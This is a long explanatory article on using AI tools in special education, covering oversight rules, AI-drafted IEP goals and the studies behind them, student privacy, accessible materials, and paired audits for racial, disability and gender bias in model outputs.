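Even for a high-risk tutor, Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require anyone to read messages before they reach the student. It requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override or ignore its output, and stop it. A trained teacher with a live dashboard and a stop button could satisfy this, even if they opened conversations only when an alert came up. US disability law, which mainly concerns access and support, doesn't require anyone to approve each message either.

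The Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply to education from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A school that buys an adaptive tutor now should ask which date the supplier is working to. A simpler duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, applies whether or not the tutor is high-risk.

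## Education plans and adapted materials for students with disabilities

Under the US Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA), a team must meet to discuss a disabled student and write the student's Individualized Education Program. A language model can draft the document for the team, but the school remains legally responsible for it. US law doesn't require anyone to approve a chat tutor's messages.

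### What IDEA requires

An IEP has to set out:

- the student's present levels, meaning how the student is doing now in schoolwork and everyday tasks
- goals for the coming year that someone can measure
- how the school will measure progress and when it will tell the parents
- the teaching, therapy and other services the school will provide, including how often and for how long
- any changes to the way the student takes tests
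- how much time the student will spend apart from students without disabilities, and why

By the time the student is 16, the plan must also cover the move to work, college or adult life.

The team includes the parents, a special education teacher, usually a general classroom teacher, someone who can commit the district's resources, and someone who can interpret the student's test results. The student attends when appropriate. In 2017, the Supreme Court held that a plan must aim for progress that suits the child's circumstances, so a plan that would suit any child with the same diagnosis isn't enough.

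The team must review the plan at least once a year, so a mistake can last that long. It can also affect the rest of the plan, because the present levels determine the goals and the goals determine the services. If the plan gives a student 30 minutes a day of help with the wrong skill, the student spends 90 hours on it over a 180-day school year. The next plan may start from the same description of the student's present levels. The error can also spread to other documents. *Teachers Are Using AI to Help Write IEPs. Advocates Have Concerns* (Blad, 2025) reports that 30% of the special education teachers in the 2025 survey used AI to summarise these plans. A science teacher who reads only the summary cannot tell what it left out.

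### Trials of AI-assisted goals

Most of the research concerns the plans' goals, which teachers find among the hardest parts to write. In *Chatting With GPT*, Rakap (2024) randomly assigned 22 novice special education teachers to write goals for five children with autism, with or without ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group wrote better goals in less time, whether or not they had previous training in writing them. The trial used an early model and had only 11 teachers in each group, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 1.2 standard deviations or more. Effects found in such small trials also tend to be overestimated.

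Rakap and Balikci (2024), in *Enhancing IEP Goal Development for Preschoolers with Autism*, repeated the comparison with 30 teachers of preschool children. Both groups received written guidelines for writing goals, and one also received a handout on using ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group's goals were again better. That group also wrote more goals for communication, social skills, movement and self-care, and fewer for early academic skills and behaviour. This may be an improvement, since young children with autism often need help with communication. But the tool may influence what a child is taught as well as how teachers word the goals, and a reviewer who looks only at the wording of each goal would miss the change.

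Edutopia's *Staying Human While Using AI for IEPs* (2026) describes a study, led by Danielle Waterfield at the University of Virginia, in which experienced teachers wrote IEP goals from a student's profile and then used ChatGPT to draft goals from the same profile. Ratings on six dimensions, including clarity and measurability, showed no statistically significant difference between the two sets. Most of the teachers thought the AI-assisted goals were as good as a special educator's or better. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT can reduce the workload "without compromising the quality of IEP goals", but a non-significant difference can't support a claim that strong. The teachers had also already worked through the profile before using ChatGPT, so they knew what a good answer might look like.

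Only the novice teachers gained, much as Tutor CoPilot seemed to help the lower-rated tutors most. Edutopia cites a 2024 study in which over half of special educators did not feel ready to write an IEP alone after their training. But someone who can't yet write a good goal may also struggle to recognise a bad one. A consultant quoted by Education Week in 2023 thought AI would make no difference if teachers lacked the capacity to write a good plan. Rakap's results suggest that was too pessimistic about the wording of goals, but they are weaker evidence on whether a novice would notice that a well-worded goal was wrong for the child.

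### A workflow in Taiwan

In *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*, Chen and Ou (2026) recorded how much teachers changed drafts by GPT-5.5, a recent model. The drafts were based on 25 parent-teacher interviews that another model had invented, so no real child was involved. For each interview, GPT-5.5 filled in a form with the parent's concerns, an annual goal and two or three semester goals. Two special education teachers then corrected the forms field by field. They accepted 64.25% of the fields as written and changed the rest.

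An acceptance rate per field makes the drafts sound closer to finished than they were. If a form had ten fields and each had a 64.25% chance of needing no change, independently of the others, the chance that a whole form needed none would be

0.6425¹⁰ ≈ 1.2%.

Corrections probably cluster in the weaker drafts, so the true figure would be higher, but a teacher should still expect to change something in most plans. But Chen and Ou counted any difference in wording as a correction, and many of the changes may have been matters of taste, so the correction rate is not an error rate.

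The teachers averaged 2.8 minutes per case, 90.5% less than the 30 minutes Chen and Ou estimated for filling in a blank form, but nobody timed a teacher working without a draft. The interviews in the pool averaged about 1,790 Chinese characters, so a teacher who reread one in full would have to read about 630 characters a minute, faster than most people read, with no time left to check the form. The teachers had already read the interviews to rate how realistic they were and may have remembered them, but a teacher working from a new interview couldn't safely go so fast.

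The two teachers agreed in all 25 cases on the child's main area of need, the number of concerns and whether a second goal was necessary. The cases may have been clear, or both teachers may have kept what the draft already said, since they started from the same one. Chen and Ou acknowledge this second risk, known as anchoring, and suggest having experts complete some forms from scratch. A school could do the same with a few plans a year. If the teacher who starts with a blank page often chooses a different main need from the teacher who starts with a draft, the draft is influencing the reviewer's judgment.

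One of their automated checks deserves wider use. Each concern on the form comes with a quotation from the parent, and a program tests whether those exact words appear in the interview. All of the experts' quotations passed, compared with 38 of DeepSeek-V3.2's 40 and 15 of GPT-5.4's 32. The instructions hadn't asked for exact copying, so many of the failures were probably paraphrases. The program can't determine whether a quotation is the most relevant one, but it can show a teacher which statements to trace back to the parent first.

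### How much time teachers save

The Taiwanese timings come from a laboratory exercise, while the evidence from everyday practice is mostly self-reported by teachers and districts. Mary Acebu, a Californian teacher in NPR's *Overworked and understaffed* (2026), used to take about 45 minutes to write three or four goals for a student, partly because she had to find the matching state standards in a thick binder. She now uses chatbots she has set up with those standards, and double-checks everything they produce. Casey Celeste, the teacher in Edutopia's article, gives ChatGPT her notes and test data with the student's name removed. She says a solid plan takes four to six hours without it and less than half that with it. Peetz Stephens (2026), in *How AI Tools Halved This District's IEP Prep Time*, reports a similar saving for a whole district.

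| Source | Task | Time without AI | Time with AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | Three or four goals | 45 minutes | Not given | One teacher's estimate |
| Edutopia | A whole plan | 4 to 6 hours | Less than half | One teacher's estimate |
| Peetz Stephens | A district's IEP preparation | Not given | Half | News report |
| Chen and Ou | Goals from an invented interview | 30 minutes | 2.8 minutes | Assumed without AI, timed with it |
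| iTherapy, cited by Chen and Ou | A whole plan | 6 to 10 hours | 30% less | The developer's figure and target |

The 30% saving in the last row is what iTherapy, a vendor that received US government funding to build an IEP tool, hopes to achieve. It is noticeably lower than what teachers say they already save, perhaps because much of the work is meetings and assessments, which a model can't do.

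As in the English lesson-planning trials, none of these figures separates drafting time from checking time. Teachers have a reason to rush the checking. Elizabeth Bettini, who studies special educators' working conditions, told Blad that these teachers work about ten hours a week outside the school day, mostly on paperwork and case management, and many schools set aside no time for writing plans.

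In the survey that Blad describes, 15% of special education teachers (about 41 of 275) had used AI to write a whole IEP or accommodation plan, up from 8% a year earlier. Some may have read and corrected the text afterwards, but the published figures don't show how many did. NPR nevertheless describes them as "relying entirely on AI". Only 22% of all the teachers surveyed had received any training on risks such as inaccuracy and bias.

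### Checking one goal against a child's record

A generic goal is easy to miss because it looks so professional. Consider an invented example, a ten-year-old with dyslexia whose plan runs from November to November. A model drafts this goal:

"By the end of the school year, the student will read grade-level text and answer comprehension questions with 80% accuracy in four out of five trials, as measured by teacher observation."

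The goal has a deadline and a number, and it would pass Chen and Ou's checks, which require positive wording and a countable target. The student's teacher then compares each phrase with his record.

| Phrase in the draft | What the record shows | The teacher's edit |
|---|---|---|
| "By the end of the school year" | The plan runs until next November | Use the plan's own end date |
| "will read grade-level text" | He answers 5 of 10 questions on a passage he reads himself, but 9 of 10 when an adult reads it to him | He will read aloud a fifth-grade passage he hasn't seen before |
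| "and answer comprehension questions" | He understands the text well once he hears it | Remove this, and keep audio versions for science and history |
| "with 80% accuracy" | He already reads 84% of the words correctly, and still struggles | 95% of words correct, at 85 correct words a minute |
| "in four out of five trials" | His teacher tests him once a week | On three weekly tests in a row |
| "as measured by teacher observation" | His mother says he stops reading if classmates can hear him | A timed reading, alone with the teacher |

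The draft goal targets the wrong skill. The boy has difficulty reading the words, but he understands a text well when he hears it. If the school lets him use audio, he could meet the goal in the first week without learning to read any better. The 80% target is also too low, since a reader who gets one word in five wrong will not understand most passages.

The new target also comes from his record. He read 40 correct words a minute last November and reads 58 now, a gain of half a word a week over 36 teaching weeks. At the same pace, he would reach 76 by next November. The plan adds a daily reading lesson, so the teacher hopes for three quarters of a word a week:

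58 + 36 × 0.75 = 85.

If the district can't provide the daily lesson, 76 is the more realistic target. A reviewer who sees only the goal couldn't tell which target is right, because that depends on information on another page of the plan.

Tests of commercial tools suggest that drafts like this one are common. For a Georgetown University law project, Mian and Obinna (2025), in *Schools Using AI Large Language Models to Meet Special Needs of Students*, tried the demonstration versions of two IEP generators, MagicSchool and Playground IEP. The vast majority of the generated plans set the standard for success at 80%, regardless of the student. Teachers have long overused that figure, so the models probably learned it from them.

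The tools also guessed at missing details. MagicSchool's tool attributed sensory problems and trouble with transitions to autistic students when the prompt had mentioned neither. When details were missing, Playground's tool sometimes included a note that it was assuming fifth grade and a topic of self-regulation, which at least warns the teacher. An invented sensory problem is harder to notice because it is plausible, and a new teacher who reads it in the plan may think a psychologist observed it.

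Mian and Obinna could not get the same plan twice from the same description. For one Jewish ten-year-old with ADHD, two versions of the plan provided time or a quiet space for prayer, and another had the student attend a monthly religious discussion group. The family had not asked for any of these provisions, which could become legal commitments.

Mian and Obinna don't give exact counts, and they tested the tools with short descriptions. A current model would probably detect the difference between five and nine correct answers if the teacher had included both scores. But it would have no access to what the mother said unless someone wrote it down. Mian and Obinna recommend that such tools produce bullet points, so that a trained person has to write the sentences. This would save less time, but a person who has to write a sentence is less likely to approve it without thinking.

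### Whether an algorithm can know a child

David Bateman, a specialist in special education law, states the main objection in the title of his post *An Algorithm Can't Know a Child*, written for the Council for Exceptional Children, the professional body for special educators. He recalls that before 1975 schools turned many disabled children away and gave many others little real teaching. To address this, the law required a plan for each child. Ariana Aboulafia of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), which ran the survey, told NPR that models built on recognising patterns are to some extent "inherently incompatible" with a process that has to be individual.

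Some parents strongly oppose using AI to write individualized education programs (IEPs). In Washington Autism Alliance's *Could AI Write an IEP*, a mother answers the title's question with "a hard no" because a plan can determine whether a child's education succeeds or fails. Blad reports that Georgia's guidance advises schools not to use AI for IEPs at all, partly because parents may see the result as disconnected from their child. Elsewhere the decision is often local. AWSA's *AI And Writing IEPs*, written for Wisconsin school administrators, leaves it to each district.

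The usual reply is that teachers weren't writing very individual plans before. Educating All Learners Alliance's *Short on Resources, Special Educators are using AI* notes that most districts use software with a fixed set of responses. Olivia Coleman, who worked with Waterfield on the study of experienced teachers, is reviewing 1,100 plans from before chatbots were widely available. She told Blad that she can often tell which ones came from the same teacher, because the language and objectives repeat. A model given a child's test results may well produce a more individual plan than software with preset responses.

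Supporters also argue that less paperwork leaves more time for the child. Fleming-Kendall (2026), a former school administrator, makes this case in a letter to Education Week. Andrea Harkins-Brown of Johns Hopkins University told Government Technology that if AI handles procedural compliance, such as completing every required part of a document that can run to 50 pages, the team has more time for substantive compliance, or making sure the plan reflects the child's needs.

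That is plausible, and *The Neglected 15%* found that students with disabilities learned more when they had human tutors as well as software. But it depends on what happens to the time saved. Acebu says she now talks to her students more, and one who couldn't read at the start of seventh grade reads confidently in eighth. She also works shorter days. She used to arrive at 6:30 and often leave after dark, and now she arrives half an hour before her students and leaves just after the last bell. She deserves the rest, and a teacher who isn't exhausted may stay in the job, but an hour saved on paperwork isn't necessarily an hour spent with a child. If a district gives its teachers bigger caseloads because they have AI, the extra work could take up all the time saved.

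The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. In *AI and the IEP*, a podcast episode about his article, Bateman argues that AI should support professional judgement, and discusses how it could make plans more individual and connect a child's present levels of performance more closely to goals and teaching. In practice, the team could decide the child's main needs before using the tool. The model would then put those decisions into words, and the team could check the draft against what it had already decided.

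### Student privacy

A model can write an individual plan only if someone gives it information about the student. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) generally stops schools from sharing identifiable student records without a parent's consent, but a school can share them with a company that works for it if the school controls how the company uses them. A teacher who pastes an evaluation into a free personal chatbot account usually has no agreement that gives the school this control. K-12 Dive reports that, according to CDT, the risk depends on the version of the chatbot and the district's agreement with the vendor. Even with an approved vendor, a data breach could expose a child's diagnosis.

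*Using AI to Transform IEP Writing*, written by a teacher, describes three precautions. The district required Google's Gemini because it had a contract with Google, the teacher switches off the setting that lets a company train on the data, and the teacher removes or shortens names. Shortening names is the least protective of the three. The teacher sometimes keeps first names or initials, and under FERPA even a record with no name can be identifiable if people at the school could work out who it describes. For example, "a fifth-grader who is blind and recently moved from Guatemala" may describe only one child in the district.

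Removing identifying details makes the plan more generic, which is the fault the reviewer is trying to prevent. A teacher can partly solve this by leaving the most identifying facts out of the prompt and adding them to the draft by hand, which also forces the teacher to read the draft.

Another solution is for schools to process student data on site. Chen and Ou trained a small open model, Breeze-7B, on 582 examples based on the teachers' corrected forms. It runs offline on a single consumer graphics card and takes about four minutes per interview. On ten new interviews, its output was closer in meaning to the experts' version than that of four much larger cloud models. The comparison favours the small model, because it had learned these two teachers' style while the cloud models had no examples to learn from. All ten interviews were invented, and none concerned self-care or sensory needs.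 The test also measured similarity to an expert's goal, not whether the goal was good for a child. Still, the result suggests that a school can sometimes get a useful draft while keeping the data private.

### Speech, touch and plain language

An education plan promises support, but teachers still have to produce the materials. Acebu also uses her chatbots to make personalised worksheets. A reviewer who doesn't use the format of these materials may not notice that an item is faulty.

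Errors in AI-drafted speech therapy materials can be small. Suppose a therapist wants ten pictures for a six-year-old who is practising the "s" sound at the start of words. A model that goes by spelling might suggest sun, soap, seal and sugar. "Sugar" starts with an "sh" sound, so the child would practise the wrong one, and a classroom assistant checking the list on paper could easily miss the mistake. "Spoon" starts with the right sound, but it may be too hard for a child who can't yet say "s" before another consonant. Only someone who has heard the child speak recently would know whether it is. The therapist should therefore approve the list, and reading it aloud would take less than a minute.

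Charts cause a different problem for blind students. A model might describe a graph of two cities' temperatures by saying that the blue line stays above the red one until they cross on Thursday. A sighted teacher can confirm this, but the description is of little use to a student reading a raised-line version, where the lines differ in texture and have no colour. It also assumes that the student knows how such a graph works, including that higher on the page means warmer. The raised version can fail too, because lines that are easy to tell apart by eye may feel like one line under a fingertip. A teacher of blind students may notice this, but someone who reads by touch every day is better placed to.

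Simplified text is the easiest of the three to check automatically, and the easiest to check badly. Many programs use the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which estimates the US school grade needed to read a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59.

A machine in a school workshop might carry the instruction "Do not open the lid unless the light is off." It has ten words and 12 syllables, which gives a reading grade of about 2.5. A model asked for shorter sentences might write, "The light is off. Do not open the lid." This version scores −0.7, so the program would count it as a clear improvement. But it forbids opening the lid when the light is off, which is the only time it is safe, and no longer warns students to keep it closed when the light is on.

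A teacher would probably catch that mistake by comparing the two versions. A fluent reader has more trouble judging whether a correct simplification works, because all of it seems easy. "Is the light on? Keep the lid shut" might be clear to one student with an intellectual disability, while another might look for a different light. Finding out requires having people with intellectual disabilities use the text. Inclusion Europe, a federation of organisations for people with intellectual disabilities and their families, asks that at least one person with an intellectual disability proofread a text before it carries the federation's easy-to-read logo.

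### When the learner or family is the expert

Adding a second reviewer helps most when that person can see what the first can't. Suppose a sighted teacher notices 10% of the faults that make a raised chart hard to feel, and an experienced touch reader notices 80%. These figures are invented, but they show how the arithmetic works. If the reviewers miss faults independently, the share that gets past both is

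(1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.8) = 18%.

With two sighted teachers, it is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The touch reader may know less about the subject than either teacher, and a teacher still needs to check the numbers on the chart.

How a reviewer asks also matters, because students often say they have understood when they haven't, especially to an adult they want to please. A teacher testing the workshop instruction could say, "The light is on. What do you do?" and watch what the student does, which tests the text better than a yes-or-no question. Schools also shouldn't use disabled students as unpaid proofreaders. For material that many students will use, a publisher can pay disabled adults to test it first, so that each student only has to report what doesn't work for them.

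Parents often know things relevant to an IEP that no record contains, as did the mother who knew when her son stopped reading. IDEA already gives parents a place on the IEP team, but they can check a draft properly only if they know which parts AI wrote. In their framework for ethical use, which Blad summarises, Waterfield and Coleman recommend telling parents about the AI, marking the text it produced and keeping a record of the edits. Parents seem open to teachers using AI for these plans. In the CDT survey, 64% of the 336 parents whose child had such a plan called it a "good idea" for teachers to use AI in "developing or informing" the plans. That wording is broad, and a parent who agreed with it hasn't necessarily agreed to a plan written entirely by AI.

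Parents also need to be able to read the IEP. At a Stanford event in 2024, developers proposed tools that would put it into plain language or translate it for the family. This could help a parent object to a goal instead of signing out of politeness. But the parent may be unable to compare the new version with the original, so a mistake could lead them to accept services they didn't understand. A staff member who knows the plan, and the family's language if necessary, should check the version the parent will rely on.

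Families now use AI models as well. *Parents Are Bringing AI to the IEP Meeting. How Should Teachers Respond?* (Stone, 2026) quotes a former preschool teacher whose students' parents used AI to turn school goals into goals for home. Kennedy Krieger Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and the IEP Process* finds AI useful for parents who are new to the process or struggle to put their concerns in writing, but warns that the text may not sound specific to their child. A teacher who receives a polished but generic letter can ask the parent to describe a recent homework session, since the description will probably contain more that belongs in the plan than the letter does.

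Parents can't take over the whole review, though. The boy's mother could say that he won't read in front of classmates, but she might not know that 80% accuracy is a poor standard for reading words. She also can't check whether the district has a teacher free for the daily lesson. If she approves a plan with a bad target, the school is still responsible for it.

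## Materials that change with a student's race, language or disability

A teacher who compares an education plan with one child's record can find a goal that doesn't fit that child, but can't tell whether the model would have written a different plan for a child with another name. Suppose a model recommends praise for most of the white students who disrupt lessons and strict consequences for most of the Black students who do the same. A reviewer could approve every plan, because each may look reasonable by itself and the bias shows only when someone compares many of them.

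### Behaviour plans for Annie, Lakeesha and Kareem

Common Sense Media (2025), an American non-profit that assesses technology for children, tested four AI assistants for teachers and rated them a "Moderate Risk" overall. Part of the test concerned behaviour intervention plans, which set out how adults will prevent and respond to a student's disruptive behaviour. The testers described a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively, and changed only the name between prompts. They used names that suggest a white student in 50 prompts and a Black student in another 50, with half of the names male and half female, according to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025).

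The testers found racial differences in two of the tools, MagicSchool and Google's Gemini. Gemini recommended "consistent non-escalating responses" to aggression and consistent positive reinforcement for Annie. It recommended "immediate" responses and reinforcement for desired behaviour for Lakeesha. Kareem's plan included clear expectations and replacement behaviours, but nothing about reinforcement or how to respond to aggression.

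In *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (Prothero, 2025), Robbie Torney, who directs Common Sense Media's AI programs, said that the AI-drafted plans for students with Black-coded names looked "pretty good" one at a time. He noticed the differences only when he compared the two full sets of plans.

Google and MagicSchool both said they could not reproduce the result, though Google removed a shortcut to the behaviour prompt while it did more testing. Chance could explain part of the disagreement. If half of one group's plans mention positive reinforcement, a comparison of 50 plans with 50 others can reliably detect only a difference of about 28 percentage points or more. With 25 girls' plans in each group, the difference would have to be about 40 points. A second test of the same size could easily miss a smaller real difference, and the companies may also have tested a newer version of the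 model.

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) reports that in July 2024, Khanmigo's IEP Assistant suggested timers to keep the student on task in 48% of the education plans it generated for one racial or ethnic group, but in only 4% and 10% of the plans for the other two. Judging by the percentages, each group had between 21 and 25 plans. The researchers compared many interventions, so a few would differ by chance, but the gap for timers is too large to dismiss as chance (p < 0.001).

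A teacher who read one of these plans would have no reason to object to a timer, which is ordinary advice. But the same teacher could have caught the inclusion of staff training, which the researchers consider inappropriate in a student's plan. It appeared in more than half of the plans in every group.

### Feedback on identical essays

Writing feedback allows a cleaner comparison because researchers can keep the student's work the same. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of Meta's Llama) comment on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders, aged about 13. They first gave the models no information about the writer, then added one sentence at a time, such as "The student is Black / African American" or a statement that the student had a learning disability.

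For each description, the researchers identified the 20 words that most clearly set the feedback apart from a comparison set. The table shows these words as a share of all the words counted. The count leaves out very common words and words about the essay topic.

| Description of the writer | Examples of the words | Share with no description | Rise with the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| English language learner | "correct", "vocabulary", "verb" | 4.9% | 3.8 points |
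| Learning disability | "easier", "shorter", "simpler" | 3.3% | 3.3 points |
| Black | "powerful", "experience", "systemic" | 1.0% | 1.9 points |
| Hispanic | "family", "cultural", "English" | 1.7% | 2.0 points |
| Asian | "respect", "culture", "academic" | 2.4% | 1.4 points |
| Female | "love", "empathy", "wonderful" | 6.1% | 0.6 points |

The use of simplifying words doubled when the prompt mentioned a learning disability. Words about evidence, reasoning and counterarguments became rarer in feedback for English learners, as did words about reasoning and analysis in feedback for students with learning disabilities. One suggestion to a student with a learning disability was to split a sentence, partly to help readers "who may struggle with longer sentences".

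These rises may be overstated, because Tan and colleagues chose the words from the same feedback in which they counted them, which made some increase certain. Choosing the words from feedback on half of the essays and counting them in feedback on the other half would have given a fairer estimate. Describing a student as white also raised the share of words associated with Black students by about a third, so part of the effect comes from mentioning any race. When the prompt contained only a name such as Lakisha or Juan, the effects were smaller and less consistent. Sparks (2026), in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students’ Writing When It Knows Their Race*, notes that the study did not include the newest models.

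No student revised an essay in response to the feedback. The small ASSISTments crossover study suggested that extra praise isn't necessarily harmful, but praise or spelling corrections may replace the criticism that would improve an argument.

Tan told The Hechinger Report that teachers should review the feedback before students see it. Such a review would catch an offensive remark or a comment that assumes too much about a student's family, but it would do little about the average difference, which is hard to notice in any single piece of feedback, according to the same article.

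### When a question mentions a disability

Some disability bias is visible in a single answer. *AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) tested 21 models on 234 general questions and 2,106 variants, nine per question, that mentioned different types of disability. One question asked how parents can support children's education at home, and one of its variants asked how they can do the same for children with vision impairments.

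The researchers scored the answers with three automated measures. VADER counts positive and negative words, and Regard classifies how favourably a text portrays people. For the third, another language model graded relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of pairs in which the answer to the disability question scored at least 5% worse.

| Measure | Pairs that scored worse, education questions | Range across all six subject areas |
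|---|---|---|
| Tone (VADER) | 59% | 47% to 66% |
| Portrayal of people (Regard) | 51% | 50% to 63% |
| Quality (model's grade) | 34% | 34% to 48% |

The 34% in the last row is the share of education pairs that got worse by any amount, not the size of the fall in quality. The study doesn't report how many pairs got better. If scores varied at random, nearly half of the pairs could get worse, so the figures for tone and portrayal are weak evidence by themselves. An answer about hearing loss may also score badly on tone because it has to use the word "loss". However, a separate comparison of average scores found that one model, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse on all three measures for questions about vision.

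The examples are more convincing than the percentages. Models suggested text-to-speech software for deaf people, captions for blind people, and a screen reader in reply to a question about textbooks for students with hearing impairments. A reviewer who knows the disability would reject these at once, but a general classroom teacher in a hurry might not, because each is a real accessibility tool.

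### Characters in generated stories

A worksheet can also carry a stereotype even when no one has described the student to the model. Teachers use models to write word problems, reading passages and short scenes, and the model usually picks the characters. Researchers have asked models for short stories in which a star student helps a struggling one. *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms* (2024) reports that "Maria" was the struggling student in about 93% of 13,346 stories. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Native Americans hardly appeared as learners. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024) groups such results into omission, subordination and stereotyping.

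The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *AI is not neutral* describes one of the stories, in which John helps Maria, who has moved from Mexico and is struggling with Spanish. A teacher might laugh at the mistake and change the school subject to chemistry, but Maria would still be the one who needs help. If the pattern recurred across 30 worksheets, the class would repeatedly see characters like Maria depending on characters like John.

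Those stories came from models that are now several generations old. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, November 2026) used newer models and found much smaller differences, though it concerned gender, and bedtime stories instead of classroom ones. It analysed 62,873 stories from 16 models, with prompts that differed only in whether the listener was a daughter or a son. In stories for sons, words about agency, such as leading or achieving, were 8.5% more frequent, and words about communion, meaning warmth and connection to others, were 6.7% less frequent.

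In a 150-word story, that comes to about 5.2 agency words for a son and 4.8 for a daughter. No parent or teacher could notice a difference of less than half a word. But with so many stories, the 95% interval around the 8.5% is only about 8% to 9%.

It is less clear whether a difference of half a word matters. Three people compared 50 pairs of stories and agreed well with one another about which character showed more agency, but their judgements were only weakly related to the word counts. The relation was much stronger for communion. Word counts can therefore show that the language differs, but not that the daughter's heroine does less.

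Developers' efforts to remove stereotypes can also overcorrect. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT's stories had too many women in some jobs done mostly by men. A test for bias should detect differences in either direction.

### How a paired audit works

A paired audit gives a model the same request twice, changes one detail about the student, and compares the outputs. It has five steps:

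1. Fix the request. Use the exact prompt, tool and settings that teachers will use, and the same student work.
2. Change one detail. If the detail is race, use several names for each group, because a single name can also suggest a student's age or family income.
3. Generate many pairs. Also submit some requests twice with no change, because a model's answers vary anyway.
4. Score the outputs blind. Remove the name or label, shuffle the outputs, and have people apply a rubric written in advance.
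5. Average the differences within pairs, and compare that average with its uncertainty.

*Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (Du, Borchers and Cukurova, 2025) included the repeated requests from the third step. Six models commented on 600 student essays, with prompts that described the writer as either John at a boys' school or Emily at a girls' school. Feedback from GPT-5 mini shifted slightly and feedback from Llama-3-8B shifted a great deal, but the study detected no effect in Gemini 2.5 Pro or DeepSeek-R1. When male words in the essays themselves were changed to female ones, feedback from all six models shifted. A tool can therefore pass an audit that changes only how the student is labelled and still respond to clues in the writing. The method measures how much two pieces of feedback differ in meaning, so people still have to read them to decide which is better.

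In an invented example, a district asks a model for feedback on eight essays, once with no description of the writer and once with a note that the writer has a learning disability. A teacher who doesn't know which feedback was written with the note scores each piece from 0 to 10 for how much the student is asked to improve the argument.

| Essay | No description | Learning disability | Difference |
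|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| 7 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 8 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The mean difference is 0.5 points, and the standard deviation of the differences, which measures their spread, is about 1.2. The 95% interval is

mean difference ± t × standard deviation ÷ √(number of pairs),

where t is about 2.36 for eight pairs. This gives 0.5 ± 1.0, or −0.5 to 1.5. The interval includes zero, so the district can't tell whether the label made any difference. A teacher who happened to see only essays 3 and 6 would have thought that the label made the feedback more demanding.

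If the district tested 200 essays and found the same mean and spread, the interval would be 0.5 ± 0.17, and it could be confident that the label lowered the demands. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.5, it would need about

(2.8 × 1.2 ÷ 0.5)² ≈ 45 pairs.

Detecting a difference of 0.2 would take about 280 pairs. Scoring 200 pairs means reading 400 pieces of feedback, or about 13 hours at two minutes each. One teacher can't do that for every tool, but a supplier or a large district can, and the result applies to every student whose teacher uses the same prompt. Someone has to repeat the audit when the supplier changes the model. The auditors should publish the prompts, outputs and scores, which would make a dispute like the one over Common Sense Media's test much easier to settle.

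Few schools have a strong reason to demand bias testing yet. *Our children need more protection from the AI that is teaching them* (Knox, 2026) proposes that any tool that teaches, assesses or tracks children should have to pass a bias test before it is eligible for a district contract. US federal policy has moved the other way. *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools* (Klein, 2026) reported on 3 December that the administration had withdrawn more than 100 education guidance documents, including one on AI bias. Guidance only explains the law, so schools must still obey the civil rights statutes, but they have less help applying them to AI.

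### Adaptation or lowered expectations

Some differences between students' materials are desirable. A student with dyslexia may need an audio version or shorter instructions, and a model that ignored the dyslexia would teach that student poorly. Tan and colleagues accept that adjusting to a student can be better than treating everyone identically, as long as teachers can see what was adjusted. An audit that counted every difference as bias would push suppliers to remove useful support.

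Muthukumarana and colleagues argue that when a child's interests are unknown, the child's gender should not systematically narrow what the stories offer. The same applies to race. Disability and language are harder because they can create a real need, but the label alone rarely shows what that need is.

*Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested models with invented student profiles that gave disability only as "disabled" or "able-bodied". In one test, GPT-4o-mini's explanations of science and maths problems had an average US reading grade of 10.6 for disabled American students and 11.3 for able-bodied ones. GPT-OSS-20B, another OpenAI model, wrote more complex explanations for disabled students in some tests. Neither adjustment suits every disabled student, since a wheelchair user does not need simpler or harder physics. Race mostly made no significant difference,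 while income mattered in every model. *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (Weissburg, Anand and colleagues, 2024) also found larger differences by income and disability than by race or sex.

A lower reading grade doesn't necessarily mean worse teaching. Gupta and colleagues compare two explanations of a circuit problem. The first, for a wealthy student at an elite Indian college, was at a postgraduate reading level. The second, for a disabled student from a poor rural family, was at about an eighth-grade level. The second covered basic ideas at such length that it hit the length limit before solving the problem. The first reached the right answer but contained an error along the way. It subtracted the lamp's 100 volts from the supply's 200 to find the capacitor's voltage, which doesn't work in an alternating-current circuit, and then got the answer by another route.

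Four questions help to separate adaptation from lowered expectations:

- Does the student still have to learn the same thing? Short sentences can ask for a counterargument just as well as long ones.
- Does the change remove a barrier that this student has? Audio helps a student who reads slowly, but a simpler argument doesn't.
- Does the change depend on evidence about the student's work, or only on the label?
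- Does the student get back to grade-level material? Torney told Prothero that easier texts can help struggling readers, but that a student who gets nothing else all year won't progress towards grade level.

Suppose a 13-year-old with dyslexia writes that community service should be voluntary because students are busy. Feedback such as "Good start! Check the spelling of 'voluntary'" is kind and accurate, but it requires less of the student than the assignment does. A better response would be "Your reason is clear. What would someone who disagrees say? You can record your answer," which keeps the task as demanding but reduces the writing.

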